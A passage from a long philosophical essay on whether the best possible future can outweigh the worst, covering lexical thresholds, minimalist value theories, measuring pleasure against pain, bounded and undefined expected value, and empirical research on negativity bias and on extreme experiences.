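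One way to avoid a jump between pains is to limit how much value happiness can add in total. Happiness could not outweigh suffering beyond that limit, but no pain would be infinitely worse than a slightly weaker one. Ord finds this unintuitive too, because close to the limit no amount of extra happiness could make even a tiny improvement. The limit also violates separability, since the value of making someone happy would depend on how much happiness already existed elsewhere.

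Tomasik accepts that there is a jump and tries to find a natural place for it. He asks whether the person suffering would, at that moment, agree to go on for the sake of something they value later. Happiness can outweigh the suffering if they would agree at every moment, but not if at some moment they would give up everything to make it stop. The jump comes at the intensity where the person would press "Stop" rather than "Continue".

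This makes the jump less arbitrary. It also needn't be sudden, because the reward a person would demand might rise steeply as the pain approached the limit. They might want a day of joy for one pain, a century for a worse one, and then refuse any offer. But the physical differences between suffering on either side of the line could be tiny. Tomasik himself presumes that what happens in the brain during extreme torture isn't infinitely different from what happens during moderate suffering, so the infinite difference in badness has to come from the moral importance of consent.

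The test also gives odd results for small pains. A person who gets nothing in return for a pinprick has no selfish reason to agree to it, so the pinprick would count as impossible to outweigh. Tomasik considers asking instead whether the person would agree if they were to experience all the world's pleasures and pains themselves. That would usually allow a paradise with a pinprick in it, but the answer would vary from person to person, and some people might not care about paradise.

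Tomasik also uses consent to answer another of Ord's complaints. In a comment that Tomasik quotes, Ord argues that anyone who gives suffering extra weight is using their own tastes to judge how bad things are for other people, like someone who claims that mushrooms are bad for everyone because they dislike them. The consent test respects most ordinary choices, such as the hungry person's willingness to stay hungry throughout the film. In extreme cases, Tomasik replies, a person doesn't have just one assessment to respect. Someone might calmly accept an hour of torture for a great reward, beg for it to stop once it began, and years later remember too little to judge. Tomasik sides with the person's assessment during the torture.

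Elliot Olds suggested a change that would give the earlier decision more influence. Suppose the person under torture could choose to return to the moment before they agreed to it, with their brain exactly as it was then. They would escape immediately but then make the same choice again. If they prefer this to ceasing to exist, they arguably still endorse the deal even while in agony. Tomasik expects he would choose not to exist.

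Several readers pointed out that ecstasy can overturn a calm decision too, since someone experiencing it might accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. It is unclear why a moment of refusal should be enough to veto a trade if a moment of ecstatic acceptance isn't enough to approve it. If ecstasy had this power, the goodness of the best future would exceed any multiple of the badness of the worst, so r would fall to zero.

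Tomasik calls this rule valid but counterintuitive, and says he prefers his own because it fits his emotions about what matters. So the test shows which suffering can't be outweighed for someone who already gives a veto to agony but not to ecstasy. It doesn't give an independent reason to think that extreme suffering can't be outweighed.

### Torturing some for the pleasure of others

Vinding argues that defenders of symmetry face a much worse problem than any of these, because their view implies that it can be right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others. If w is 1, an hour of bliss for two people outweighs an hour of equally intense torture for one. A larger finite weight only raises the number of people who must benefit, to 101 if w is 100.

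Utilitarians usually reply that nobody should commit such torture in practice, or that the case is unrealistic (Vinding cites Lazari-Radek and Singer). Vinding answers that utilitarianism still has this implication in theory. He also thinks similar choices are quite realistic, because people who work on creating happy lives could have prevented extreme suffering with the same effort, and for a strict consequentialist, allowing the torture is no better than inflicting it.

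A defender of symmetry who isn't a consequentialist can also reply that r concerns only how good outcomes are, so torture can be wrong even if r is 1 and torture produces the better outcome. Mogensen makes a similar point about Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. He thinks they sympathise because the city wrongs the child, and notes that leaving does nothing to help her. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and that saving her would destroy the city, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify letting her suffer.

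Vinding objects that the child's misery, though horrific, is mild next to the worst suffering, so the story is a poor test. He adds that people may be reluctant to destroy an existing city, so it would be fairer to ask whether to create the city and the child together from nothing. This is essentially Tomasik's button with more people on the happy side. The appeal to wrongdoing doesn't apply here, because nobody uses the child as a means. Defenders of symmetry are committed to saying that creating both would make things better, which many of them would accept.

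### No independent positive goods

On a minimalist view, the choice in Tomasik's room is easy, because the blissful minds add no value that could outweigh the tortured one's suffering. Gloor's version, tranquillism, holds that the value of an experience depends only on whether the person feels a need for it to change. A contented person looking out of a window and a person in ecstasy both have perfect experiences, with a value of zero. Someone at the window who craves the ecstasy has a worse one. Friendship and knowledge still matter, but only because they prevent or relieve loneliness, fear and other bad things.

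The appeal of this view depends partly on introspection. Vinding finds nothing in happy states such as excitement or gratitude that makes them a true opposite to suffering. He suggests that people may pursue pleasure mainly to relieve cravings and needs. He also cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many episodes of unusually intense bliss but denies that pleasure exists as something positive. These reports deserve some weight because the people making them are familiar with pleasure. But plenty of people who enjoy music or love would describe the experience as good in itself, and introspection alone can't settle who is right.

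Another argument compares preferences to promises. If you have made a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but being able to keep a promise is no reason to make one. Similarly, there may be a reason to satisfy a preference someone already has, but no reason to create one in order to satisfy it. If so, a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, an unsatisfied one is worse, and a future in which everyone gets everything they want is worth the same as an empty one.

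The natural objection is that the same reasoning seems to apply to suffering. A mind that never exists would not miss joy, but it would not enjoy relief from suffering either. The argument needs the further premise that unsatisfied preferences count against a future while satisfied ones never count in its favour, which assumes from the start that complete satisfaction is only neutral. The promise analogy gives this premise some support, because knowing that you would break a promise is a reason not to make it. But a promise creates something like a debt, and it is far from obvious that feeling joy is only like repaying one.

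Ord tests the view by imagining a utopia full of love, excitement and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose every pleasure except muzak and potatoes. Someone who counts only suffering is indifferent to this loss, and Ord thinks you would have to be crazy to choose the duller world. A minimalist can answer that real people would miss what they had lost, and that their longing would be bad. But if the change also removed every memory of the old life and any desire for it, the minimalist would have to agree that nothing of value was gone.

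Tomasik, who gives happiness some weight, comes close to accepting this. He imagines beings that want only paperclips. They would be glad if someone filled the universe with paperclips, but he sees no urgent reason to create such beings and then make the paperclips for them. He feels much the same about creating happy people, and admits that giving priority to suffering is as much a personal commitment as wanting paperclips would be.

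A minimalist can still compare futures by giving the worst one a value of −1. The running example has a 1% chance of the worst future, so survival is worth −0.01. Raising the chance of the best future from 10% to 90% wouldn't help unless it also lowered the chance of bad futures.

This makes extinction look better whatever the probabilities are, provided that extinction leaves the universe empty of suffering. But Vinding points out that a surviving humanity might reduce the suffering of wild animals, or take the place of an alien civilisation that would cause more. If extinction left a 2% chance of a future elsewhere as bad as the worst one, and a surviving humanity would prevent it, extinction would be worth −0.02 and survival −0.01. Even a minimalist would then want humanity to survive.

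## The view that the two extremes cannot be measured against each other

Nearly every argument so far, including those for giving suffering extra weight, assumes that a pleasure and a pain can be equal in size. In his 2017 reply to Shulman, Knutsson asks what that could mean. As a parallel, he asks whether a joule can produce as many "fearons" (units of felt fear) as "pridons" (units of felt pride). Nobody can answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and better engineering wouldn't help. Knutsson thinks the claim that H = D is unclear in a similar way, though he doesn't say that the two cases are exactly alike.

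He also doubts that pleasure and pain come in amounts that anyone can add, subtract or compare per joule. If they don't, even a perfect instrument would have no unit in which to measure them.

A defender of symmetry can reply that fear and pride are just different feelings, whereas pleasure and pain are opposites, like heat and cold. Whether this is true depends on what pleasure and pain are. Klocksiem (2010), in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness*, notes that it is hard to explain why they are opposites if each is a particular sensation, because it is unclear how two sensations could be opposites. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends dimensionalism, the view that pleasure and pain are the two sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. If that is right, a pain and a pleasure can be equal in amount by lying equally far from the middle, though we would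 still need a way to measure those distances.

### What a unit could be

One of the main proposals for comparing pleasure with pain is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a feeling that the subject can detect. If a person can tell apart 40 steps between neutral and a toothache, and 40 between neutral and the pleasure of a good meal, the two count as equal. Knutsson grants that an experiment to count these steps is perhaps imaginable for moderate human feelings. He finds it much less clear what a just noticeable difference would be for a fish, or for hardware that does not yet exist.

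The method could also give absurd answers. Suppose an engineer builds a mind that can distinguish 10,000 steps between neutral and a mild itch, while a human can distinguish only 100 between neutral and agony. By this count, the itch is a hundred times as bad as the agony. Knutsson expects that some of us would consider it cheating to build a machine to maximise just noticeable differences, because the machine wouldn't be suffering especially severely.

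Counting neurons, which Shulman mentions as a source of data, has a similar problem. An agony and an ecstasy that each involve a million neurons are equal only if a neuron contributes as much to one as to the other. To check this, we would need a pleasure and a pain that we already know to be equal.

Even with an agreed unit, H = D would leave open which extreme is more intense, because H and D are rates per unit of energy. Suppose hedonium and dolorium each yield 1,000 units from 100 joules. The hedonium might consist of a hundred minds, each with a pleasure of intensity 10, and the dolorium of one mind with a pain of intensity 1,000. H would then equal D, although the pain would be 100 times as intense as each pleasure. Knutsson points out that a hedonistic utilitarian cares only about the sum. The best design on that view is the one with the largest total, and nobody knows whether it would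 concentrate the units in one mind or spread them over many.

This matters a great deal to anyone who agrees with Mayerfeld that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. Under the earlier rule, where badness is the square of intensity divided by 10, the single pain has a badness of 100,000, while the hundred pleasures are worth 1,000 in total. With these designs, r would be 100, even though H = D.

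H and D also leave out the energy needed to make the hardware and its software, which Knutsson thinks may be lower for pain. Suppose a hedonium machine and a dolorium machine each use 100 joules to produce 1,000 units, but the first takes 50 joules to build and the second takes 20. Once construction is included, the same amount of energy produces 1.25 times as much pain as pleasure.

### Where the neutral point lies

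Suppose someone solves all these problems and puts every experience a certain kind of mind can have on one scale from 0 to 1, like the rewards in Tomasik's learning program. The best future is full of such minds at 1, and the worst contains equally many at 0. If the neutral point is at n, the best state is 1 − n above it and the worst is n below it, so r = n/(1 − n) when w = 1.

| Neutral point | Best state above neutral | Worst state below neutral | r |
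|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No value |

The span between the best and worst states is the same in every row, so we can't infer anything about r from a being's whole welfare range. Changing the units doesn't affect r either, since doubling every number on the scale doubles both distances. The value of r depends entirely on where experiences stop being bad and start being good.

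Some philosophers would defend the last row. The Center for Reducing Suffering reply to Shulman cites Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so nothing lies above neutral. The first row describes minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which respond to differences between greater and lesser pleasures and never feel pain. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* considers whether engineers could make such minds, but expresses great confusion about the answer. Even if they could, this would tell us about only one kind of mind, and a designer who wanted to produce suffering would choose another.

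Small errors in placing the neutral point matter much more near the top of the scale. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.55 raises r from 1 to about 1.2, but moving it from 0.9 to 0.95 raises r from 9 to 19. Someone who suspects that most experience is at least slightly bad should therefore be very unsure about r, even if they are fairly sure about the scale.

For whole futures, extinction may not be exactly the neutral point. Suppose that, compared with an empty universe, the best future is worth 1 and the worst −1, but human extinction would leave wild animals whose lives add up to −0.1. The best future is then 1.1 better than extinction and the worst is 0.9 worse, so r is about 0.82.

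### Units defined by moral indifference

One way to get a common unit for pain and pleasure is to define it by a moral comparison. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient*, Shulman remarks that some people do this. In an online discussion of suffering-focused ethics, one participant treated the remark as a proposal. A pain and a pleasure would count as equally intense if we were morally indifferent between them, in the sense that one exactly makes up for the other. A person could then decide whether a wedding day is worth a day-long headache by comparing the units of pleasure in one with the units of pain in the other.

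The other participant objected that this definition leaves no way to state the difference between classical utilitarianism and views that give suffering more weight, since both would then agree that equal units count equally. They preferred a notion of intensity with no moral content, and thought that people already have a rough one. For example, a stubbed toe is less intense than a depressive episode, and a tasty snack is less intense than a party with close friends. They added that defenders of symmetry need this notion too, because without it those defenders couldn't complain that suffering-focused views treat equally intense feelings unequally.

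The objection seems right, and the definition also achieves less than it appears to, because it fixes w at 1 without changing r. Suppose that a joule produces pain and pleasure of equal intensity on some morally neutral measure, and that a person gives the pain three times as much weight. Then w is 3, D/H is 1, and r is 3. If this person switches to units defined by indifference, each old unit of pain becomes three new ones. Now w is 1 and D/H is 3, so r is still 3. The switch has moved the moral disagreement from w into D/H, which looks like a matter of engineering.

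Knutsson makes a related complaint about Shulman's suggestion that we can tell traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by the trades they would accept between hedonium and dolorium. If two people disagree about such a trade, one of them may give pain more weight or may expect dolorium to be more efficient, and we can't tell which from the trade.

Someone with a lexical view can't use these units. If no amount of pleasure makes up for the worst agony, the agony has no finite size in them.

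### Asking with a gamble

The gamble used at the start to define r, between the best and worst futures, doesn't require units of feeling. If someone judges the gamble equal in value to nothing at all when the chance of the best future is p, then r is p/(1 − p), so p = 0.99 gives r = 99. Pluralists can use this method too, since the two futures can contain goods and bads of any kind.

The method turns a moral judgement into a number but provides no evidence for that judgement, because a person choosing p has to rely on their own sense of how bad the worst future is compared with how good the best one is. The method is also imprecise when r is large. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases r from 99 to 999, and few people have a feel for the difference between those chances.

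Attitudes to risk distort the answer as well. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, gives an example of three outcomes with moral values of 0, 1 and 2. A cautious person might assign them utilities of 0, 99 and 100, where utilities are the numbers that the person multiplies by probabilities when choosing. Let the three outcomes be the worst future, nothing at all and the best future. Their moral values are evenly spaced, so r is 1. But this person would refuse an even gamble, which has an expected utility of 50, because nothing at all has a utility of 99. They would insist on a 99% chance of the best future, and the formula would report that r is 99. (With Pettigrew's risk-weighted rule at k = 2, the same values would lead someone to ask for a 71% chance, and r would appear to be about 2.4.)

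The distortion can also hide an asymmetry. Another of Wilkinson's utility functions takes the fourth root of the size of each value and keeps its sign, which makes a person cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. Suppose the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so this person would accept a 10/11 chance of the best future, and r would appear to be 10. Surveys that ask people about lotteries therefore measure a mixture of their values and their attitudes to risk.

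Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this problem by defining value through gambles. On their definition, the cautious person's r really is 99. This is the right number to multiply by probabilities, but making a further allowance for risk would count the same caution twice. It also doesn't measure how much pleasure or pain the two futures contain, so we can't use it to confirm or refute H = D.

Some people won't be able to name any chance at which the gamble and nothing at all are equally good. Suppose the gamble seems clearly worse than nothing at 60%, clearly better at 99%, and not better, worse or equally good at any chance in between. Then r has a range, from 1.5 to 99, instead of a single value. The range still settles some cases. For every r within it, survival is a good bet if the best future is 200 times as likely as the worst, and a bad bet if the two are equally likely. In the running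 example the best future is ten times as likely, and this person has no verdict. They have no reason to fall back on r = 1, which is outside their range.

### Whether a best and a worst exist

On many moral views, value has no upper or lower limit, so no possible future is the best or the worst. Adding another happy galaxy would make any future better, and adding another miserable one would make it worse. On these views, only limited resources set the extremes. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, a civilisation starting from Earth could affect up to 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way achieves one 20-billionth of the feasible value.

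They also note that around the 1920s cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If good and bad both grow in proportion to resources, both extremes are larger by the same factor and r is unchanged.

Unbounded views that count every galaxy equally imply that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people live in our solar system at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free. Many people reject this implication, which is one motive for thinking that goodness has a ceiling.

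An upper limit on value doesn't require a matching lower limit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think any meaningful lower limit is implausible. However bad a dystopia is, they argue, it seems that a larger or crueller one could be twice as bad. They distinguish separate bounded views, which limit the total good and the total bad before combining them, from joint views, which subtract the bad from the good and then apply the limits. In a world near the lower limit, it could be right on a separate view to add a vast amount of suffering to gain a little happiness, because the extra suffering hardly counts. On a joint view, it could be right to take an even gamble between adding vast suffering and adding just enough good to cancel the suffering that already exists.

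If value has a ceiling but no floor, r depends on the size of the universe. Suppose that r was 10 on the old estimate of that size and that the best future was already close to the ceiling. If the universe turns out to be a billion times larger, the best future is barely better but the worst is a billion times worse, so r rises to about 10 billion.

Removing the floor brings back part of the original problem, because tiny chances of enormous disvalue then dominate every decision. The ceiling only prevents tiny chances of enormous value from doing so. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that joint views of this kind may generally favour extinction. Anyone who rejects that implication needs a floor and must accept its odd consequences. Neither problem is a reason to put the floor exactly as far from zero as the ceiling.

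Bounds also change how mixed futures are valued for a given r. If r = 1, the universe that is three quarters happiness and one quarter suffering is worth 0.5 on the additive view. On a separate view with a ceiling of 1 and a floor of −1, the happiness and the suffering may each be large enough to come close to their limits, so the universe is worth about 1 − 1 = 0. On a joint view, the happiness left after subtracting the suffering may be enough to come close to the ceiling, so the universe is worth about 1. People who agree that r is 1 can therefore rank this universe about level with extinction, halfway between extinction and the best future, or almost as good as the best future.

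Both bounded answers have extreme versions. On a symmetrical separate view that puts the happy solar system at least halfway to the ceiling, one star system's worth of suffering is enough to remove half the value that the whole affectable universe could achieve. On a joint view where the happy solar system is nearly the best possible future, a future with a million galaxies of good, a million galaxies of equally weighty bad and one happy solar system is also nearly the best possible.

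The limits might instead apply to everything in the universe, including any alien civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that humanity's contribution would then be so small that its value would be roughly proportional to the resources it used. But on a view that treats good and bad separately, the rates for each could still differ. If the universe already contained so much happiness that adding more hardly counted, but far less suffering, r could be enormous because of what aliens had done.

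### When the future has no expected value

If value is unbounded, the sums that use r may have no answer. In the published version of *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined, even if every possible future has a finite value.

The standard example of such a gamble is the Pasadena game. It yields 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 0.69 in this order but can add up to any total in a different order. The rules of expected value don't specify an order, so the game has no expected value.

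Wilkinson describes how the real future could be similar. Beyond some date, perhaps a thousand years away or perhaps a billion, we have no specific evidence about what will happen. By then life may have spread into many clusters, and the expansion of the universe may have carried them too far apart to affect each other, so a disaster in one couldn't reach the rest. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and Wilkinson assumes that founding new ones is at least as likely.

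In the simplest version of this model, each time the total number of years lived by all the clusters quadruples, the chance of reaching that total only halves. Larger futures therefore add more to the expected value, without limit. If the average year could be either good or bad, the good futures contribute an infinite positive amount and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, and the sum of the two is undefined.

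Wilkinson argues that if the model has any probability above zero, the future as a whole has no expected value, whatever else might happen. The earlier formula pB − qrB then can't be applied, because however good a future is, a better one is possible, so there is no best future whose value B could represent.

Defining the extremes by percentile still gives an answer, but the answer depends on how likely the futures are as well as on how good or bad they are. Suppose a bad year is as bad as a good year is good, and good futures are twice as likely as bad ones. In this model, the future at the 0.01st percentile is only about a quarter as bad as the future at the 99.99th percentile is good, so r is about 1/4 even though good and bad years count equally.

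One solution is to use a utility function such as the fourth root, which shrinks the extremes enough for the sum to be defined. Wilkinson shows that risk-neutral people can instead use what he calls Invariant Value Theory. It removes the same small probability from the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, then takes the expected value of the rest. The gamble's value is the limit of this figure as the probability removed approaches zero. Under this theory, a perfectly symmetrical future has a value of zero, the same as extinction.

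On this theory, survival is infinitely better than extinction if good futures are even slightly more likely than equally large bad ones, and infinitely worse if they are slightly less likely. In the first case, any increase in the chance of survival, however small, is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive today. Critics could also call it arbitrary to cut equally from both ends, since one could cut twice as much from one end as from the other. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts give every symmetrical gamble the value at its midpoint.

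In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) reaches the same verdict on symmetrical gambles from more general principles. One principle is that adding the same amount to every outcome, or multiplying every outcome by the same positive number, should never change which of two gambles is better. Another is that reversing the sign of every outcome should always reverse the ranking. If a symmetrical gamble were better than zero, reversing every sign would therefore make it worse than zero. But the reversal leaves a symmetrical gamble unchanged, so the gamble can't be better than zero. By the same reasoning it can't be worse, so it must be equal to zero.

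The principles also determine the value of some gambles that aren't symmetrical. One such gamble yields −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the same as an even chance of getting −2 or playing the game again with every result multiplied by −2. If the game is worth x, then x = ½(−2) + ½(−2x), so x = −1/2. Goodsell shows that, with a further assumption about continuity, the Pasadena game is worth the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, which is also the value the series approaches in its usual order.

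None of this implies that r = 1. Goodsell's symmetries concern how gambles compare once their outcomes have values, and they allow a year of misery to be a hundred times as bad as a year of happiness is good. He also assumes that value has no limit in either direction.

However, r matters less when the principles are combined with a model like Wilkinson's. Suppose that good futures are 20 times as likely as bad ones, that a good year is worth 1 and a bad year −100, and that the chance of the clusters living more than n years in total is 1/√n. Under the break-even rule, survival is a bad bet, because 20 is less than 100. But a good future worth more than 1 million requires more than a million years, and the chance of such a future is 20/21 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,050. A bad future worth less than −1 million requires only more than 10,000 years, and its chance is 1/21 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,100.

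The good total is twice as likely as the bad one, and at every other threshold the ratio is at least that high. Goodsell's axioms imply that such a gamble is better than nothing, so survival is a good bet. In this model, good futures only have to be more than √r times as likely as bad ones, which here means 10 times instead of 100.

This is hard to accept. Someone who learned how many years the clusters would live, whatever the number, would calculate that survival was worse than extinction, since a 20/21 chance of 1 doesn't make up for a 1/21 chance of −100. They know this in advance, yet under the principles they should prefer survival until they learn the number. Goodsell cites several decision theorists, starting with Leonard Savage, who argue that value must be bounded. If they are right, the extremes have finite limits, and r depends on moral judgements about how far each limit is from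 zero.

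## What is known about the strongest pleasures and pains

People judge how far each extreme lies from zero based on what they and others have felt and on research into humans and other animals. Most of that research concerns quarrels, criticism and bad moods, and very little concerns extremes, so anyone who uses it to estimate r has to extrapolate a long way.

### Negativity bias

Psychologists use the term "negativity bias" for the tendency of bad things to affect people more than good ones. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister et al., 2001), the best-known review of the evidence, concluded that the tendency holds across a broad range of psychological phenomena. Shriver lists some of the review's examples in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*. The amount of negative interaction between partners predicted the success of a marriage far better than the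 amount of positive interaction. Bad environments strongly affected children's development, while good environments had only a small effect. People spent more time thinking about bad events than good ones, and pessimism predicted their health better than optimism did.

These findings are about influence, not intensity. For example, most children may develop well in any tolerable home and badly in a violent one. Violent homes would then have the larger effect even if the misery in them were no more intense than the happiness in other homes.

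Some of the effects concern speed. In one experiment that Shriver describes, people looked at pictures of pleasant or unpleasant places and then identified the emotion on a face. After 200 milliseconds, the unpleasant places made them quicker to recognise anger, while the pleasant ones had no similar effect. After 1,000 milliseconds, both kinds of picture had an effect. Reacting quickly to danger is useful, but the speed of the reaction is weak evidence of how bad the danger feels.

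A diary study comes closer to measuring feelings. Participants recorded their emotions for 56 days, and other people rated how good or bad each day's events would be for an average person. On days with similar numbers of good and bad events, participants reported significantly more negative feeling than positive. This suggests that people are more sensitive to bad events, but it doesn't show how strong either kind of feeling can get.

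Larsen and Prizmic estimated that bad is about 3.14 times as strong as good, based partly on work by Fredrickson and Losada, who studied two groups of college students. Flourishing students reported 3.2 and 3.4 times as much positive feeling as negative in the two groups, while the rest reported 2.3 and 2.1 times as much. Fredrickson and Losada proposed 2.9 as the minimum ratio for flourishing, but other researchers have since disputed that threshold.

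Even if the threshold were right, it would not show how much pleasure it takes to offset pain. Flourishing meant functioning well in 6 out of 11 areas of life, which is much better than being at the neutral point. If it took 2.9 units of positive feeling to cancel one negative unit, a student with a ratio of 2.3 would be worse off than someone who felt nothing at all. Nobody measured whether this was true, and it seems unlikely for most students who fall short of flourishing.

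In learning experiments, an apparent difference in strength between reward and punishment can have another cause. Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, quotes a review of studies in which rats and people chose between two options and generally learned faster from punishment than from reward. One explanation is that being wrong is more informative. Someone who answers correctly may have guessed, while someone who answers wrongly learns that their theory was false and, with only two options, what the right answer was. With more options this advantage shrinks, and a study with four categories found no difference between the two kinds of feedback. In patients with Parkinson's disease, drugs that replace dopamine reversed the usual pattern, making positive feedback more effective. So the advantage of punishment depends on the task and on brain chemistry.

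### Separate systems in the brain

A defender of symmetry could accept that people need three units of pleasure to make up for one of pain, and rescale pleasure so that those three units count as one. Shriver replies that this requires evidence that pleasure and pain contribute to well-being in the same way, and he thinks neuroscience gives us reason to doubt that they do.

Studies of brain damage and direct stimulation suggest that pleasure and pain depend on different core regions. One review of brain scans found 16 regions that are active in both, but this overlap doesn't establish symmetry, because scans don't distinguish activity that excites other neurons from activity that inhibits them, or show which regions a feeling depends on.

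Pain has at least two pathways. One represents a pain's location, type and intensity, and the other makes it unpleasant. People who take morphine often say that they still feel the pain but that it bothers them less. Some patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex say the same, and damage to the insula can cause pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but aren't bothered by it. When researchers injected excitatory chemicals into the anterior cingulate cortex of rats, the rats avoided a place where nothing had hurt them. After injections of inhibitory chemicals, rats did not avoid a place where they had been hurt.

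Pleasure depends on other areas. Stimulating the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum or part of the brainstem increases signs of enjoyment. Of these, only the ventral pallidum also seems necessary, since damage to it leaves people and other animals unable to feel pleasure.

Shriver's main argument begins with evidence that wanting and enjoying can occur separately. In one study, people chose solutions containing small amounts of morphine over salt water, although they reported no extra pleasure. Rats with damage to their motivational system still made the facial expressions of pleasure when they tasted sugar, but no longer tried to get it. Other rats ate eagerly while their faces showed dislike. Shriver thinks that suffering can't be separated from the desire for it to stop, because the same brain areas seem to produce both the unpleasantness and the wish to avoid it. He concludes that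 pleasure and suffering are wholly different types of experience, and that we can't assume they matter in the same way.

Part of this contrast comes from Shriver's definitions. He counts a pain as suffering only if it is unpleasant, and holds that nobody can suffer without some desire for the suffering to end. Someone could equally define bliss as a pleasure that a person wants to continue, which would make bliss inseparable from desire too. The experiments are also less conclusive about pain than about pleasure. A lesion that removes both unpleasantness and avoidance may have damaged two neighboring systems. Shriver acknowledges that later results could undermine his suggestion.

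If he is right about the anatomy, the consequences for r are fairly limited, because two separate systems can have equal maximum outputs. Reducing Suffering suggests a reason for having two systems that has nothing to do with how much each feeling matters. Suppose one group of neurons represents pain by firing slowly and pleasure by firing quickly, with a maximum of 100 signals per second. If neutral is 50, the neurons waste energy by firing constantly when nothing is happening. Moving neutral down to 20 saves energy but leaves only 20 steps for pain and 80 for pleasure. With a separate group for each, both can rest near zero and rise to 100, so pain is no longer limited to 20 steps and pleasure has the same range.

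If pleasure and pain shared nearly all their mechanisms, as Minsky thought possible, a limit on one would probably also limit the other, which would support symmetry. Separate systems weaken this argument, because we then have to find each limit on its own.

### How intense feelings get

Some people think the intensity of both pleasure and pain is long-tailed, meaning that most experiences are mild and a few are many times more intense. A pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, tried to test this. The organiser received 110 responses and discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots, leaving 50 women and 47 men with an average age of 36.5. Respondents named their three best and three worst experiences, rated each out of 10, and said how many times better or worse one was than the next.

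Participants most often named falling in love (42 mentions) and the birth of a child (41) among their best experiences, and the death of a father (19) and childbirth (16) among their worst. A quarter of the participants said their worst experience was at least four times as bad as their second worst. The organiser compared these answers with two simulations of 100 people who had each lived 17,000 days. When the intensity of a day's pain followed a normal distribution, the worst day was never more than about 1.3 times as bad as the second worst. When it followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail, the ratios looked much more like the survey's.

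But that lognormal simulation used a standard deviation of 5 for the natural logarithm of pain, so the worst of 17,000 days would typically be over 200 million times as painful as the median day. A simpler explanation is that people who say "ten times worse" often just mean "much worse".

The survey has other weaknesses, many of which its organiser admits. The instructions didn't specify whether to compare minutes or months, or whether to include emotional pain. A wording error spoiled the comparison between the second and third worst experiences, and another question, as printed, was how many times better the second-best experience was than the best. The ratings are also hard to interpret, since kidney stones averaged about 6 out of 10, and some people rated a kidney stone or migraine as low as 1.1 despite listing it among their three worst experiences.

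Most importantly for r, the survey didn't ask anyone to compare a pleasure with a pain. The birth of a child averaged 9.2 and the death of a mother 9.4, but a joy and a grief with the same rating may not be equally intense. The organiser also counted 124 kinds of bad experience and 77 kinds of good experience. These counts are weak evidence that suffering is more varied than happiness, because a broken arm, leg, foot, ankle and hand each counted as a different kind.

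The other evidence for long tails is mostly the testimony of people with unusual experience. Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insects sting him, rated the pain from 1 to 4 and said each step was roughly a tenfold increase. A sting rated 4 would then be a thousand times as painful as one rated 1. On a scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is supposedly ten times as intense as a 5. If every step on that scale multiplies the pain by the same amount, a 10 is only about 63 times as intense as a 1. Both scales are based on rough impressions, and neither covers pleasure.

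Some people with epilepsy report feeling intense joy just before a seizure. Dostoevsky described this joy in a letter, and a character in *The Idiot* says that a few seconds of it are worth ten years of life. If ten seconds were worth ten years, each second would be worth about 30 million ordinary ones. Such testimony is a counterexample of a kind to Mathison's claim that no short euphoria seems better than a lifetime of mild pleasures. Few people would take the figure literally, but the figures for pain come from the same sort of testimony.

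If feelings do have long tails, small differences between pleasure and pain at ordinary intensities could become large at the extremes. Suppose both are lognormal with the same median, but the logarithm of intensity has a standard deviation of 1 for pleasure and 1.5 for pain. A pain at the 75th percentile is then 1.4 times as intense as a pleasure at the same percentile, while the strongest pain in 17,000 is about seven times as intense as the strongest pleasure in 17,000. Someone who had felt only milder pleasures and pains might reasonably think the two were nearly equal in intensity. Estimating the standard deviations well enough to detect such a difference would take far better data than this survey provides.

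### Heaven, hell and oblivion

A survey of blog readers included a gamble similar to the one used earlier to define r. A commenter on Chi's post cited the survey to dispute her claim that hardly anyone thinks the best happiness is better than the worst suffering is bad. By the commenter's count, about 10% of answers preferred a gamble with a less than 50% chance of heaven, and hell otherwise, to certain oblivion.

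The survey, reported in Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016), asked people on Twitter and Tumblr how sure they would have to be of going to heaven before they preferred a world with both heaven and hell to one where death always ends in oblivion. Of the 1,090 respondents, 320 demanded certainty of heaven and 69 would accept certain hell (29% and 6%, if everyone answered the question). The post doesn't report the 10% figure or the number of people at each point in between.

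The 10% seems to be weak evidence about happiness. Of those 109 people (out of 1,090), 69 would apparently take hell with no chance of heaven. Their answer can't mean that heaven is good enough to make up for hell, because they wouldn't get heaven. They may prefer any existence to none, may have pictured a mild hell, or may have misread the question. Only the other 40 or so, about 4% of all respondents, needed some chance of heaven but less than 50%.

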